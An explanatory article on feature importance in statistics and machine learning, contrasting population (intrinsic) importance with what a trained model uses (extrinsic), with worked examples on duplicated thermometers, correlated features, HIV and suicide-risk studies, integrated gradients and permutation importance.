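# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Feature Importance: What the Outcome Depends On and What a Model Uses

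## Two questions about a feature's importance

Feature importance measures how much an input variable contributes to predicting an outcome. Hospitals use it to learn which test results best predict that a patient will return within a month, and banks use it to learn which entries on an application form affect a credit score. The term covers two quantities. The first, which statisticians call intrinsic importance, is how much worse the best possible predictions for the population that the data come from would be without the variable. The second, extrinsic importance, is how much a single trained model's outputs or errors depend on the variable. Plainer names are population importance and model importance. The same variable can score zero on one and high on the other, even when the model never makes an error.

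### The basic terms

A feature is one input variable or a named group of them, and the outcome is the quantity to predict. In an HIV example from *Inference for model-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, 2022), the outcome is whether a strain of the virus resists a particular antibody. The features are about 800 properties of the strain, such as the amino acid at a given position in its outer protein. The data cover 611 laboratory-made viruses.

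Those 611 viruses are a sample. The population is the probability distribution they were drawn from, which determines how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. The choice of population matters because a feature that helps predict resistance among strains from one region may be useless among strains from another.

A trained model is a function f that takes the feature values x and returns a prediction f(x). Training uses a sample to choose f, which is fixed once training ends. A loss is a penalty for a single prediction, used to judge f; the usual choice for numerical outcomes is squared error, (y − f(x))². The expected loss, E[(Y − f(X))²], is the average penalty over the whole population rather than a particular sample. Predictiveness measures the same thing with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The best-known version, R², equals 1 minus the expected squared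 error divided by the variance of the outcome. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average outcome has an R² of 0.

The oracle predictor is the function with the lowest expected loss among all functions of the available features. Under squared error it is the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases with the same feature values. The population and the choice of loss define the oracle predictor, and in practice one can only approximate it. It can also be wrong often, since the features may leave much of the outcome undetermined.

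Population importance is then the difference in predictiveness between the oracle and the best function of the features that remain when one is removed. This definition doesn't involve a trained model. Model importance depends on a particular f, and there are many ways to score it. For a penalized linear regression, *Extrinsic variable selection*, a guide to the variable-selection package flevr, uses the absolute value of the feature's coefficient.

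The distinction between marginal and conditional relevance concerns only the population. A feature has marginal relevance if it is statistically associated with the outcome when considered by itself. It has conditional relevance if it carries information about the outcome beyond what all the other features carry. A feature with marginal relevance has no conditional relevance when another feature duplicates it.

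### Two identical features

Let X₁ be a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), let X₂ be an exact copy of it, and let the outcome be Y = X₁. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the readings of two perfectly accurate thermometers in the same room, and Y the temperature to be predicted.

With both features available, the oracle predicts Y exactly, so its R² is 1. Without X₁, the best prediction is x₂, which is still exact, so the R² stays at 1 and the population importance of X₁ is 0. By the same argument, the population importance of X₂ is 0. Without either feature, the best prediction is the constant 0, the expected squared error is the variance of Y, and the R² falls to 0. The pair together therefore has a population importance of 1, the highest possible value.

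Three models all predict the outcome perfectly: one returns x₁, one returns x₂, and one returns their average. We can see which inputs each model depends on by raising one input by 1, holding the other fixed, and recording how much the output changes.

| Model | Expected squared error | Output change when only x₁ rises by 1 | Output change when only x₂ rises by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
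| f = x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The population importance of X₁ is 0 whichever of the three equally accurate models is trained, but its model importance varies because the models range from ignoring X₁ to relying on it entirely.

No amount of data from this population can distinguish the three models. With probability one, every observation has x₁ = x₂ = y, so the first model's prediction x₁, the second's x₂, and the third's (x₁ + x₂)/2 all equal y. Any statistic that depends only on the data and the predictions, such as test error, likelihood, or a cross-validation score, is therefore the same for all three.

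The ambiguity extends far beyond three models, because w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ is also perfect for any number w. With w = 5, the model is 5x₁ − 4x₂, and raising x₁ alone by 1 raises its output by 5. The population therefore doesn't limit how strongly a perfect model can depend on X₁, and the training procedure determines w.

Separating the models requires an input that never occurs in the population, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, for which they return 1, 0 and 0.5. Anyone who can run the models can do this test, and it shows what each one depends on. It cannot show which model is right for that input, because the population contains no such case and therefore no outcome to compare with the predictions.

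Exact copies are rare in real data, but near copies give almost the same result. If the second thermometer has a small random error with standard deviation 0.01, losing the first one lowers the oracle's R² by about 0.0001, while the model f = x₁ still depends entirely on the first thermometer. Williamson gives the example of predicting how well toddlers read from their age and foot size. Each feature has zero importance because the other is already included. Strictly, age has zero importance only if foot size carries all the information that age does, so for real children its importance would presumably be small and positive. Neither kind of importance is a causal effect, since foot size predicts reading ability but larger feet don't improve it.

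In the thermometer example, either thermometer used alone raises the R² from 0 to 1, so each has a marginal importance of 1 but a conditional importance of 0. *Types of VIMs*, a documentation page for the vimp package, which estimates population importance, defines the two quantities separately and computes both for whether an HIV strain belongs to the viral subtype 01_AE. The score there is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen resistant strain gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen sensitive one. The marginal estimate is 0.013 and the conditional estimate is 0.002, with standard errors of 0.107 and 0.056, so they are no evidence that the two importances differ for this subtype.

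### What a scientist needs and what an auditor needs

Someone deciding what to measure needs to know population importance. One of Williamson's examples is whether it is worth extracting text from doctors' notes to predict hospital readmission. The answer depends on how much the notes, used as well as possible, would improve predictions based on what the hospital already records. It doesn't depend on how much a particular model relies on the notes, because the hospital could train another one.

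The HIV work was similar. *A unified approach to model-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, 2019) describes trials in which volunteers received infusions of either an antibody called VRC01 or a placebo. Researchers wanted to compare the viruses that later infected people in the two groups. A virus has a huge number of sequence features, and testing every one leaves little statistical power after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the researchers wanted a short list drawn up beforehand from other data. A list taken from one trained model could be badly wrong. If two positions in the protein vary together and the model uses only the second, the first scores zero, although it may be the position that the antibody touches. Population importance for single features wouldn't solve this, because both positions would score about zero. Scoring them as a group would, and the researchers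 did define 13 groups of features to score.

A model can also fail to use information that no other feature supplies. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables and let Y = X₁ + X₂. The oracle's R² falls from 1 to 0.5 without X₂. The model f = x₁ does not use X₂, so the model importance of X₂ is 0. A scientist who concluded from this that X₂ is uninformative about Y would stop collecting a feature that accounts for half of the variance in Y.

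An auditor has a different job. The model is already in use, and the auditor wants to know what will change its decisions. Go back to the two thermometers and suppose that the first one fails and reads 0 from then on. The model f = x₁ now predicts 0 every time, and its expected squared error jumps from 0 to 1. The model f = x₂ carries on perfectly. The average predicts half the true value and has an expected squared error of 0.25. Population importance in the original population gave no warning of any of this, since it was 0 for the first thermometer whichever model was running. (The failure also creates a new population, in which X₂ has an importance of 1. This is one reason to name the population every time.)

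An auditor checking whether a lending model uses a legally prohibited attribute also has to examine the model itself. The model may depend on the attribute even if its population importance is zero, although another feature would have served equally well. If the population importance is high, the model may still not use the attribute and may predict less accurately as a result.

Many people need answers to both questions. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, note that an investigator may want to know both what predictive information a variable contains and how the deployed prediction procedure uses it.

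### Where the words come from

The two ideas are older than their names. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman published the random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. He also gave a way to score how much a forest relies on each feature, by scrambling the feature's values and measuring how much the forest's error rises. In *Statistical Modeling*, published the same year, Breiman (2001) divided the profession into two cultures, one that assumes a specific probability model for the data and another that uses prediction algorithms and treats the mechanism behind the data as unknown. Importance scores from algorithms suited the second culture well, but it wasn't obvious what they revealed about the mechanism.

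van der Laan (2005), in *Statistical Inference for Variable Importance*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, turned the procedure round. The usual practice was to learn a predictor first and then read an importance for each variable off the result. Van der Laan proposed to begin by defining the importance of each variable as a number that the population determines, and only then to work out how best to estimate it. A decade later Díaz and colleagues (2015), in *Variable Importance and Prediction Methods for Longitudinal Problems with Missing Variables*, put the complaint against scores of Breiman's type more bluntly: such a score corresponds to no statistical or causal parameter, and so its clinical relevance is unclear. That is a fair objection from a clinician who wants to learn about patients. It has little force for someone who wants to learn about the forest.

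The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" importance appear in Williamson's 2019 dissertation. An earlier review had listed three meanings of variable importance: the change in a model's output when an input changes, the contribution of uncertainty in the inputs to the response, and the strength of dependence between inputs and response. Williamson merged the last two into "intrinsic" importance and called the first "extrinsic". The terms are easy to swap, and one sentence in the dissertation's own section on intrinsic measures calls those measures extrinsic. The reasoning behind the names is clearest in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), which requires that an intrinsic measure be defined without "the external specification of a particular prediction algorithm". Intrinsic importance is unrelated to "intrinsically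 interpretable" models, such as short decision trees, which are simple enough for a person to read directly.

The same four statisticians had earlier published a population measure based on R². In a commentary on it, *Discussion on "Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques"*, Lu and Ishwaran (2020) drew the line less sharply and argued that Breiman's score and the new one share a principle. Both subtract the prediction error with the feature from the error without it. On this view, the main difference is how one gets a model without the feature, and scrambling is a fast way to imitate one. The imitation can fail badly, as it does with the thermometers. The best model built without the first thermometer predicts as well as f = x₁, but scrambling that thermometer's readings raises the expected squared error of f from 0 to 2, which is worse than always guessing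 the average.

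## Population importance: definition and estimation

Scrambling a feature imitates a model that lacks it. Population importance needs no imitation, because its definition already includes the best predictor without the feature. In the notation of Williamson and colleagues, the importance of a feature, or a group of features, s is

ψ = V(f₀, P₀) − V(f₀,ₛ, P₀).

P₀ is the population, V(f, P₀) is the predictiveness of a function f in it, and f₀ is the oracle predictor. f₀,ₛ maximises V over the functions that do not depend on s. Each of these is also a function of the full feature set, so f₀,ₛ can never have higher predictiveness than f₀, and ψ is never negative.

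f₀,ₛ can use the remaining features completely differently from f₀, so it isn't just f₀ with one input blanked out. This is why losing one thermometer doesn't make predictions worse when there is a second one beside it.

The definition leaves the choice of V open. For a yes-or-no outcome, coded 1 or 0, common alternatives to R² are accuracy, the AUC, and a deviance score, which is the fraction of the uncertainty (entropy) in the outcome that the predictions remove. In the table, μ₀(x) is the average outcome among cases with feature values x, and π is the overall share of ones. The last column applies each score to a made-up medical test that comes out positive for half of all patients. The disease is present in 30% of patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative, and the test result is the only feature.

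| Score | V(f, P₀) | Oracle predictor | Importance of the medical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R² | 1 − E[(Y − f(X))²] / Var(Y) | μ₀(x) | 0.063 |
| Deviance | 1 − E[Y log f(X) + (1 − Y) log(1 − f(X))] / [π log π + (1 − π) log(1 − π)] | μ₀(x) | 0.065 |
| Accuracy | P(Y = f(X)) | 1 if μ₀(x) > 1/2, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| AUC | P(f(X) < f(X′)) for a random case X with Y = 0 and a random case X′ with Y = 1 | μ₀(x) | 0.156 (ties count half) |

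The test has zero importance when measured by accuracy, because the best guess for every patient is "healthy" with or without the test, and that guess is right 80% of the time. So a feature can triple a patient's risk and still have no importance if the score only counts correct guesses.

For R², the definition has a simpler form. Let μ₀,ₛ be the average outcome given only the remaining features. Then ψ equals E[(μ₀(X) − μ₀,ₛ(X))²] / Var(Y), which is the average squared change in the best prediction when s is removed, as a share of the outcome's variance.

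### Estimating it from a sample

Because f₀ and P₀ are unknown, analysts use a plug-in estimate, which replaces f₀ with a fitted predictor and P₀ with the sample. The analyst trains one predictor on all the features and another on all the features except s, scores both on the data, and subtracts. With accuracy as the score, the estimate is the share of cases the full predictor gets right minus the share the reduced predictor gets right.

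When an analyst plugs a flexible machine-learning fit into a formula, the error of the result often shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the normal rate for an average over n cases, and the analyst has to add a correction. Williamson and colleagues showed that importance scores of this type need no correction. Because f₀ is a maximiser, a small error in estimating it has almost no effect on the value being maximised.

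For R² we can work this out exactly. Split the error of a fitted predictor f into two parts, Y − f = (Y − f₀) + (f₀ − f), and square it. The cross term, 2(Y − f₀)(f₀ − f), averages to zero, because Y − f₀ averages to zero at every value of x. What is left is

V(f₀, P₀) − V(f, P₀) = E[(f(X) − f₀(X))²] / Var(Y).

The fit's error affects predictiveness only through its square. If Y has variance 1 and the fit is typically off by 0.1, predictiveness falls by 0.01.

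The squared error of the fit must be smaller than the random variation in the score due to sampling, which is of order n^(−1/2). The error itself must therefore shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, sampling noise is of order 0.01, so the fit should typically be off by much less than 0.1.

This requirement is weaker than the n^(−1/2) rate of a correctly specified regression, but it can still be hard to meet. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) show that for smooth functions of d features, the best general-purpose method reaches the required rate if the true function has more than d/2 derivatives. For 20 features, that means more than ten derivatives. With hundreds of features, we can only hope that the true function is simple enough, for instance because only a few features matter.

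For accuracy, the argument also requires that few cases have a true probability very close to 1/2, where a tiny error in the fit can flip the prediction. For the AUC, it similarly requires that few pairs of cases have nearly equal probabilities.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on which formula is used. In the population, E[(μ₀ − μ₀,ₛ)²] equals the difference between the two expected squared errors. But plugging fitted predictors into the first expression leaves an error proportional to the error of the fits. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that the second expression avoids this.

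A random forest fits some of the noise in its training cases, so its score on those cases overstates how well it predicts. This inflates the scores of the full and reduced predictors by different amounts, so subtracting one from the other doesn't remove the error. Cross-fitting addresses this by scoring each case with predictors that weren't trained on it. With five parts, for example, it trains both predictors on four, scores them on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the scores. In the theory, cross-fitting also removes a condition that would otherwise limit how flexible the learning algorithm can be.

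### Why zero is the hardest value to test

When the true importance is positive, the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, and a standard 95% confidence interval is valid. The interval is not valid when the true importance is zero, which is a problem because researchers often want to know whether a feature has any importance.

If ψ = 0, the full and reduced oracles usually make the same prediction for every case, so their losses are equal in each case and not just on average. The main source of random variation in the estimate then vanishes, leaving only error from the two fits, which follows no standard distribution. The usual standard error also shrinks to zero, so a test that divides the estimate by its standard error can produce far too many false positives or almost none.

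Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate this with a toy problem, estimating μ², the square of a mean, by squaring the sample mean. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1. If μ = 1, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.2 and a roughly normal distribution, and quadrupling the sample halves the error. If μ = 0, the estimate can never fall below the true value. It averages 0.01 for a sample of 100, and quadrupling the sample cuts the error to a quarter. When μ is close to zero, the behaviour is between these two cases. Verdinelli and Wasserman knew of no confidence interval that is correct for every value of μ and as short as possible at each.

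Williamson and colleagues solve this with sample splitting. They estimate the predictiveness of the full predictor on one half of the data and that of the reduced predictor on the other half. Because the two estimates come from different cases, their random variation no longer cancels, and the difference is approximately normal even when ψ = 0, except for a feature set that predicts nothing at all. Cross-fitting also divides the data but solves a different problem, and an analyst can use the two together.

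Splitting the sample reduces statistical power. With 1,000 cases and two predictors that are both 80% accurate, each half has 500 cases, so each accuracy has a standard error of 0.018 and their difference has a standard error of 0.025. At the 5% level, the test can detect a feature only if the estimated accuracy with it is more than four percentage points higher than without it. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval instead of splitting the sample, by adding a constant divided by n to the squared standard error. They consider their method, the split, and a third proposal that adds random noise to be basically the same, since each restores validity by making the interval longer than ideal. Williamson and colleagues themselves list a more powerful test as an unmet need. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) describes the same loss of validity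 for a permutation-based measure, where a plain t-test gives too many false positives, especially when features are highly correlated.

Even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample, so Williamson and colleagues also let the analyst test whether ψ exceeds a chosen threshold β rather than zero.

### A simulation with known answers

To check the method, Williamson and colleagues generated data from a probit model. The features X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the probability that Y = 1 is Φ(2.5x₁ + 3.5x₂), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Under this model, the oracle is right 92.73% of the time with both features, 79.13% without X₁, and 69.16% without X₂. The true accuracy importance is therefore 0.136 for X₁ and 0.236 for X₂. On the AUC scale, the values are 0.105 and 0.221. A second version added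 two features with no effect on Y.

The researchers drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 4,000. They estimated the importances with four kinds of predictor: a probit regression, a generalized additive model (a regression that fits a smooth curve for each feature), a random forest, and the Super Learner, which blends several algorithms in the proportions that predict best in cross-validation.

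Without cross-fitting, the bias of the two most flexible methods, the random forest and Super Learner, didn't shrink fast enough as the samples grew, and the coverage of their 95% intervals didn't climb to 95%. The probit regression and the additive model did fine without cross-fitting, and all four methods worked with it. For a feature with zero importance, the false positive rate of the split-sample test stayed at the chosen level with cross-fitting and exceeded it without.

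These conditions were favorable because the features were independent and the algorithms that the Super Learner could blend included probit regression, which matched the true model exactly. In further experiments with many irrelevant features, estimates from small samples were more biased and their intervals missed the true value more often, but both problems shrank as the samples grew. With a real dataset, nobody knows whether the learner has come close to the oracle.

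### Correlated features

Even a perfectly estimated importance can be surprisingly low when features are correlated. Let Y = X₁ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ are normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise is independent of both. With both features available, the oracle predicts x₁, whatever the value of x₂. Without X₁, its best prediction is 0.9x₂. The variance of X₁ − 0.9X₂ is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so losing X₁ adds only 0.19 to the expected squared error. It would add 1 if the features were uncorrelated, and about 0.02 if their correlation were 0.99. Losing X₂ adds nothing in any of these cases.

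Verdinelli and Wasserman show that in a linear model Y = βX + θZ + noise, dropping X increases the squared error by β²γ², where γ² is the part of the variance of X that Z can't predict. Here β = 1 and γ² = 0.19. The increase is smaller when Z predicts X well, an effect they call "correlation bias" and consider more serious than the difficulty of testing whether the importance is zero.

"Bias" is a loaded word for this, because 0.19 correctly measures how much worse predictions would get. It doesn't measure β, which is how strongly the outcome depends on X₁ when X₂ stays the same. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that some applications call for measuring the loss in prediction accuracy.

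Defining importance as a yes-or-no property avoids part of the problem. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) counts a feature as structurally important if no function of the other features can reproduce the best prediction exactly. By that definition, X₁ is important whether its correlation with X₂ is 0.9 or 0.9999, and stops being important only when X₂ is an exact copy of it. The definition identifies the right feature here but doesn't show how much that feature matters.

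Images are an extreme case of overlap, because a pixel's neighbours nearly always predict its value. Suppose that each pixel in a patch of 100 records the same brightness T plus independent noise, and that the outcome is T itself. If T and the noise both have variance 1, the best prediction from m pixels has an expected squared error of 1/(m + 1). Removing one pixel raises the error from 1/101 to 1/100, a loss of about 0.0001. Removing all 100 raises it to 1, a loss of 0.99. The 100 single-pixel losses add up to only about 0.01, so they can't be combined into the importance of the patch. The analyst has to remove the whole patch and measure the loss.

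Redundant features need grouping before the analysis starts. Williamson and colleagues recommend forming groups from background knowledge, as the HIV researchers did. Without such knowledge, a clustering algorithm can form them, but nobody has yet shown how to keep the confidence intervals valid when the same data determine both the groups and the scores. Zhao and Williamson define importance for groups that may overlap, so one feature can count towards several groups.

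A group score doesn't show which members carry the information, and in photographs a fixed patch may be the wrong group, since the same object can appear anywhere in the frame. *iLOCO* (2025) gives a way to find pairs of features that belong together. It adds the losses from removing each feature alone and subtracts the loss from removing both. For the two thermometers this gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A strongly negative value indicates that the two features matter together and can replace each other, while a positive value indicates an interaction.

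### Definitions that give redundant features credit

Some researchers prefer to change the definition of importance rather than group the features. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) consider a scientist who studies which genes relate to a disease. If several genes rise and fall together, they carry the same information about the disease, and the scientist would call them equally important. They call this the "natural" scenario and contrast it with an engineer's "model" scenario. This distinction is much like the one between population and model importance.

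Their measure for the natural scenario computes how much adding the feature would improve the best prediction from each subset of the other features, and keeps the largest improvement. They prove that it's the only measure with three properties: a feature's score is at least the loss in predictive performance from removing it from the full set, removing other features never raises its score, and no measure with the first two properties gives lower scores.

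Each thermometer now has an importance of 1, because it adds that much when neither is already available. Adding an exact copy of a feature to the dataset doesn't change any feature's score. The measure also gives credit to features that are predictive only in combination. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips shows heads, neither coin predicts anything alone, but each gets full credit because it determines the outcome when added to a subset containing the other coin.

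However, the scores don't add up to a meaningful total. The two thermometers' scores sum to 2, although there is only 1 to explain. The scores also take a lot of computation, since p features have 2^p subsets and each subset needs its own predictor. Sampling some of the subsets gives only a lower bound on each score.

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, replace the search over subsets with a single transformation. Before scoring a feature, they remove the other features' dependence on it, using methods that fairness researchers developed to remove a protected attribute from data. The score is how much predictiveness the feature adds to the transformed set. In the correlated example, X₂ becomes X₂ − 0.9X₁, which is independent of X₁ and useless for predicting Y, so X₁ receives the full score of 1. With this method, the number of predictors to train grows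 in proportion to the number of features.

The researchers compared marginal contribution importance with its ultra-marginal version on data from 571 breast cancer patients, where the task was to predict which of four types of cancer each patient had. Ten of the 50 genes have a known link to breast cancer. The researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients to destroy any link. Over 200 runs, both measures gave all ten linked genes a positive importance. Marginal contribution importance also gave all 40 shuffled genes a positive median score. The ultra-marginal version correctly gave zero to 97.5% of them when it used linear regression to remove the dependence, and to 77.5% when it used optimal transport. In an hour, it could score about 4,000 features with linear regression or 3,000 with optimal transport, compared with 130 for an approximate form of marginal contribution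 importance and 19 for the exact form.

The test is strict on marginal contribution importance because it counts any median above zero as a mistake, however small. Still, a measure that keeps the largest of many noisy estimates will tend to be positive for pure noise. The ultra-marginal scores were much less stable from run to run, with a spread of 42% of the typical score for the regression version, against 7% for marginal contribution importance. On hydrological data with more overlap between features, neither removal method made the other features independent of the one under study.

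Verdinelli and Wasserman compute decorrelated importance in a hypothetical population where the feature of interest is independent of the other features, but the relationship between the outcome and the features is unchanged. X₁ then has an importance of 1 whatever its real correlation with X₂. The table gives the importance under each definition, in units of squared error, for the example with a correlation of 0.9.

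| Definition | X₁ | X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population importance | 0.19 | 0 |
| Marginal contribution importance | 1 | 0.81 |
| Ultra-marginal importance | 1 | 0.81 |
| Decorrelated importance | 1 | 0 |

X₂ scores 0.81 even though it adds nothing once X₁ is known. Janssen and colleagues defend this kind of credit with an argument from the statistician Ulrike Grömping. X₂ might influence X₁, which in turn influences Y, or X₁ might influence both X₂ and Y. Observational data can't distinguish these cases, and in the first one X₂ is a cause of the outcome. Someone choosing candidates for an experiment would therefore want to include X₂, but the score could mislead someone deciding which measurements to stop paying for.

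The decorrelated measure gives the tidiest answer in the table, but it requires extrapolation. X₁ and X₂ differ by 2 or more in about one in six cases in the imagined population, but in fewer than one in 100,000 in the real one. The estimate therefore depends on the outcomes of cases that are almost absent from the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman found that the fully flexible estimate was often inaccurate for this reason. They recommend assuming a partly linear form for the relationship, so that the estimate relies on this assumption where data are lacking.

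The importance of features that are exact copies can't be determined. With the two thermometers, the prediction w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ fits equally well for any w, and making them independent would give the first one an importance of w². *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that if a feature is perfectly correlated with the others, it is reasonable to conclude that the data can't reveal its importance. The ordinary definition instead gives an importance of zero, with no indication of this uncertainty.

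Newer proposals in this family differ in how they remove the correlation between features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) builds decision trees and reweights the cases at each split so that the candidate feature is uncorrelated with the others. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses optimal transport to map the features to uncorrelated underlying variables. As with the plug-in estimate above, errors in the fitted parts affect its estimate only at second order.

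### One feature, many values

All of these quantities depend on the population, as the formula β²γ² shows for the ordinary definition. If the correlation between X₁ and X₂ drops from 0.9 to 0 in a new group of patients, the importance of X₁ rises from 0.19 to 1, although Y depends on X₁ exactly as before. The importance of X₁ would also fall in a group where X₁ hardly varies, as age does in a study of people between 60 and 65.

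The analyst should choose the feature set and the score to suit the purpose. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to outcomes such as the time until a person acquires HIV, where some people leave the study before the event occurs. Designers of vaccine trials want to recruit people at high risk, so an appropriate score measures how well the predictions separate high-risk from low-risk people. The designers can then drop onerous questions that add little to that separation.

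A study of suicide prevention shows how much these choices matter. Williamson, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Inference on summaries of a model-agnostic longitudinal variable importance trajectory*, used records of 343,950 mental health visits by 184,782 people at two American health systems. They sampled up to six visits per person, at least 90 days apart, and predicted whether a suicide attempt would follow within 90 days, which happened after about 0.5% of visits. They examined the importance of the ninth item of a standard depression questionnaire, which asks about suicidal thoughts.

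Averaged over the six visits, the item's AUC importance was 0.129 with no other information, 0.092 given age, sex and earlier self-harm, and 0.016 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.034) given everything else in the record. A clinic that knows nothing else about its patients therefore gains a lot by asking the question, but it is not firmly established that the item improves predictions at all for a health system with full records.

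The researchers examined whether importance changes over time, and on the AUC scale it barely did. The estimated trend for the item alone was 0.008 per visit, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.029. They also tried a different score, the share of all attempts that come from the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk. On that score, the importance of the item alone appeared to rise by 0.051 per visit, with an interval well above zero.

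There are good reasons to distrust that climb. The estimates averaged only 0.002 over the six visits while rising by 0.051 per visit, so some must have been negative, which a true importance can't be. In simulations with 5,000 people, the 95% intervals for this score contained the true value only 54% to 69% of the time when the researchers added a feature to a small base set. The population also changed. Only 4,093 people in the sample had a sixth visit, so the last estimate describes patients who kept coming back for well over a year. Even a solid trend could reflect who was left rather than a change in the question's importance.

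## Measuring what a fixed model uses

Population importance describes the best possible predictor, which nobody has. A trained model is easier to study because anyone with access to it can choose an input and observe the output. In the two-thermometer example, raising one reading by 1 was enough to measure its effect, because a step of 1 has the same effect everywhere on a linear function. In a neural network, the effect depends on the starting point and the size of the step. Methods use different steps, so one method can return zero and another a large number for the same model and feature.

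### Gradients, paths and ablation

The gradient of f with respect to feature j, written ∂f/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which the output changes when xⱼ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, it is the coefficient. For an image classifier, a picture of the absolute gradient at every pixel is called a saliency map. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients, so few measures need less computation.

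A gradient describes a function only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this limitation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

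Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a completely black image. The score of feature j is

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα.

To compute integrated gradients, one averages the gradient over evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the true integral.

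Scores from any other smooth route from the baseline to the input also add up correctly, but the straight line is the only single route that always treats two features alike when they play the same role in f and have the same values. Integrated gradients also depends only on f, the input and the baseline, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs for every input get identical scores. Some older methods that pass a score backward through the layers, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, can give those two networks different scores, so they partly measure how a network computes its function.

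Ablation is a cruder method that sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records the change in the output or the error. The broken thermometer that always reads 0 was an ablation. The results can differ from those of integrated gradients even for a simple function such as f = min(x₁, x₂), another example from Sundararajan and colleagues. At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each feature a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the actual change in the output. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the path from the baseline to the input.

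### Shuffling a column

Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests, but it works for any model. It gives each feature a score for a whole dataset. The analyst measures the model's average error, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and measures the error again without retraining. The feature's score is the rise in error. Because shuffling is random, analysts usually average the scores from several shuffles.

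In the example with correlated features, Y = X₁ + ε, where ε is independent noise with variance σ². X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the model is f = x₁. Before shuffling, the prediction error is ε, and the expected squared error is σ². After shuffling, the model returns X₁′, a value from the same distribution that has nothing to do with this case. The error is now

Y − X₁′ = X₁ − X₁′ + ε.

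These three terms are independent and have mean 0, so their variances add up to 1 + 1 + σ². The expected squared error has risen by 2.

The population importance of X₁ is 0.19, roughly a tenth of that, for two reasons. First, shuffling gives the model wrong values of x₁, which raises the error more than leaving x₁ out. A model that lost x₁ and always predicted the average would have an error only 1 higher, which accounts for a factor of 2. Second, f does not use X₂, whereas the best predictor without X₁ would rely heavily on it. This accounts for the remaining factor of about 5.

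The result holds more widely. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) shows that when the true relationship is a sum of separate functions of each feature, shuffling feature j in that sum raises the squared error by twice the variance of its own term. In a linear model, this is 2β²Var(Xⱼ), where β is the coefficient. Some researchers halve the score to remove the factor of 2. Half of the permutation importance of X₁ is 1, which matches its decorrelated importance because shuffling is a practical way to make a feature independent of the others.

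Two identical thermometers give readings x₁ and x₂, and a model predicts w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂. Shuffling the first column changes the prediction by w(X₁′ − X₁), so that column's score is 2w². The score is 2 for the model f = x₁, 0.5 for the average of the two readings, and 50 for 5x₁ − 4x₂, although all three models predict perfectly.

Published accounts seem to disagree about whether permutation importance falls as two features become more correlated. Gregorutti and colleagues find that it does when each feature has a fixed correlation τ with the outcome, because the coefficients shrink as the features provide more of the same information. With τ = 0.6, each feature's score falls from 0.72 when the two are uncorrelated towards 0.18 as their correlation approaches 1. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, the score doesn't change. The score stays above zero in both cases, which agrees with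 the argument in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) that it need not vanish for near copies. Population importance does vanish in both cases as the correlation approaches 1.

### Inputs that never occur

Shuffling a column also breaks its link with the other columns. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the score depend as much on predictions for pregnant men as on predictions for pregnant women. Shuffling can also produce arithmetically inconsistent values. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes an input that is the logarithm of an image's size divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling that input alone produces images whose measurements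 are inconsistent with each other.

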